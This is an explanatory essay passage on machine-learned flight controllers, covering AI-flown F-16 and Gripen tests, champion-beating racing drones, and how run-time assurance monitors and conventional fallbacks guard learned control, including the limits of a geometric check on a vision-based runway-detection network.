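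In 2023 the ACE agents flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of 21 test flights, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

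Besides the pilots, the jet was protected by automatic "safety trips", which engineers had proven on the same aircraft in the late 1990s, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that every test with the AI was therefore no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, although he called the agents "completely unproven robots".

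The ACE agents probably worked above the innermost control loop. On the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues' system sent commands for roll rate and load, and conventional software worked out how to move the control surfaces. If the ACE agents sent their commands the same way, they chose violent manoeuvres from moment to moment but did not have to keep a naturally unstable aircraft steady.

Saab (2025), the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen E fighter, announced three flights in which Centaur, an AI agent built by the German company Helsing, took control of the jet for combat beyond visual range. The flights took place over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot on board who could take over, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. The third flight was against a real Gripen D. For that flight, the team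 varied the starting distances, speeds and angles and cut off command-and-control data, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E fighter jet*.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) gives a different account, in which the first two tests ran "via a simulator" and a pilot carried out Centaur's commands in the third. Saab's account is more likely to be right, since Saab ran the tests. If Shephard's is right, the Gripen flights provide little evidence about learned control. Either way, Centaur decided where to fly in a long-range engagement, which is an outer-loop task, and there is no sign that it moved the control surfaces directly.

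In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes parallel tests of an agent from an outside developer and of safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Kohler does not explain how the agents were trained, so some of them may not have been learned controllers.

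In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit called VENOM. The pilot on board can flip a switch to return to human control. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the conventional inner loop is probably still in place too.

### Learned inner loops

The best evidence for learned control of the inner loop comes from small unmanned aircraft. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2023 that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A network trained by reinforcement learning commanded thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller turned these into motor speeds. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a network that commanded the motors directly. That network grew out of the European Space Agency research that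 also produced Izzo and colleagues' quadcopter controllers.

These drones had no trusted monitor or fallback controller to protect them from a bad command. Crashes were acceptable because nobody was on board and the course was closed. Swift lost ten races, eight of them because it hit a gate or its opponent. That is a good record for a racing pilot, but the crash rate is many orders of magnitude too high for an airliner.

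Piloted aircraft have rarely used this approach outside NASA's F-15 flights. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has flown over two decades with a neural network helping to control all six directions of motion. A human safety pilot is its fallback.

### What the flights can and cannot show

These flights show that a controller trained largely in simulation can cope with a real aircraft. The agents handled real sensors, delays and opponents, and Swift and the Delft drone beat some of the world's best human pilots.

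The 21 flights of the X-62A provide almost no evidence about rare failures. If each had lasted two hours, 42 hours without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence only that failures occurred less than about once every 14 hours. Even that would be too generous, because the flights did not all test the same controller. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and in 2022 engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

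The safety trips made this safe, so the flights are better evidence for the trips than for the agents. It would be most informative to know how often the trips took control from an agent, and why. Kohler said that no pilot used the safety switch in the dogfights, but the trips work automatically, so they could still have taken control.

The monitor and fallback controller need to be tested separately from the neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a hypothetical X-62A test in which a network joins another aircraft in formation. The test plan includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network, so engineers can deliberately trigger the collision-avoidance and boundary functions rather than wait for the network to make a mistake.

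### When the monitor cannot check the truth

Run-time assurance works best when trusted sensors can measure how close the aircraft is to a safety limit, such as a height, a load or the edge of an airspace. Camera-based landing is harder to monitor. If a network provides the only estimate of the aircraft's position relative to the runway, a monitor that relies on the same estimate will not detect the network's errors.

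*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometric check for such mistakes. A neural network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates its uncertainty about each one. Software then calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners, and uses the runway's known dimensions to work out where its corners would appear from there. It rejects the result if the gaps between the two sets of corners are too large for the network's estimated uncertainties.

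The team trained the network on the LARD collection of landing images and tested it on 1,261 others. Its average error was under one pixel, and its uncertainty estimates were nearly right but needed to be about 20 per cent larger. The team then simulated a fault in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position is consistent with that placement, and the test statistic clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

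But the check has only two numbers with which to expose a contradiction, because four corners give eight and the aircraft's position and attitude use up six. Valentin and colleagues warn that the check weakens as the errors at the corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect them if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network shifts all four corners as if the aircraft were ten metres further left, the corners still match a possible position, so the check misses the error. Mistaking a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one could go undetected for the same reason.

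The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers compare signals from several satellites to find a faulty one. Shared errors are much more likely here, because one network estimates all four corners from the same image, while separate satellites seldom develop the same fault at the same time. The study used only images, with no aircraft responding to the estimates. The method is useful for detecting faults, but it could not provide a level A guarantee by itself.

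An independent sensor would help more. A satellite position accurate to ten metres would reveal the 184-metre error, and the aircraft could then abandon the landing, a well-practised fallback. The same position would not reliably reveal a sideways error of eight metres, which might matter on a narrow runway in fog. A sensor accurate enough to catch every dangerous error could guide the landing itself, so the camera network would not be essential.

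### Whether the learned part is still critical

The objector's best reply is that if the fallback provides the guarantee, a failure of the learned controller can no longer cause the loss of the aircraft by itself. By the usual definition, the learned controller is then not performing a flight-critical function, while the guard, which is conventional software, is. On this view, relying on run-time assurance means accepting the objection rather than answering it.

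This is correct as a point about definitions. Nagarajan and colleagues themselves say that people easily mistake run-time assurance for a way of certifying complex flight controllers, when it actually keeps the operation safe by confining them. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) likewise accepts that the learned part may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

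But the rejoinder succeeds by narrowing the claim. People usually take "machine learning is unsuitable for flight-critical control" to mean that a learned controller should not fly the aircraft, and with a guard, it does. If the fallback takes over for 30 seconds once in every 100 hours, the learned controller is in command for more than 99.99 per cent of the time. It determines how smoothly the aircraft flies, how much fuel it burns and whether it wins a dogfight. It lacks the authority to cross the boundary, but few engineers would give that authority to any single piece of complex software.

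The objection still holds for emergencies that the fallback cannot handle. A guarded controller can be trusted only where its fallback also works, so it offers no certified way out of these emergencies, and the crew would have to trust the learned controller without a guard. Rushby makes this point about damaged aircraft. If an aircraft lost part of a wing, the guardrail could be removed to let an adaptive controller try to save it, but he thinks that an automatic switchover would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one.
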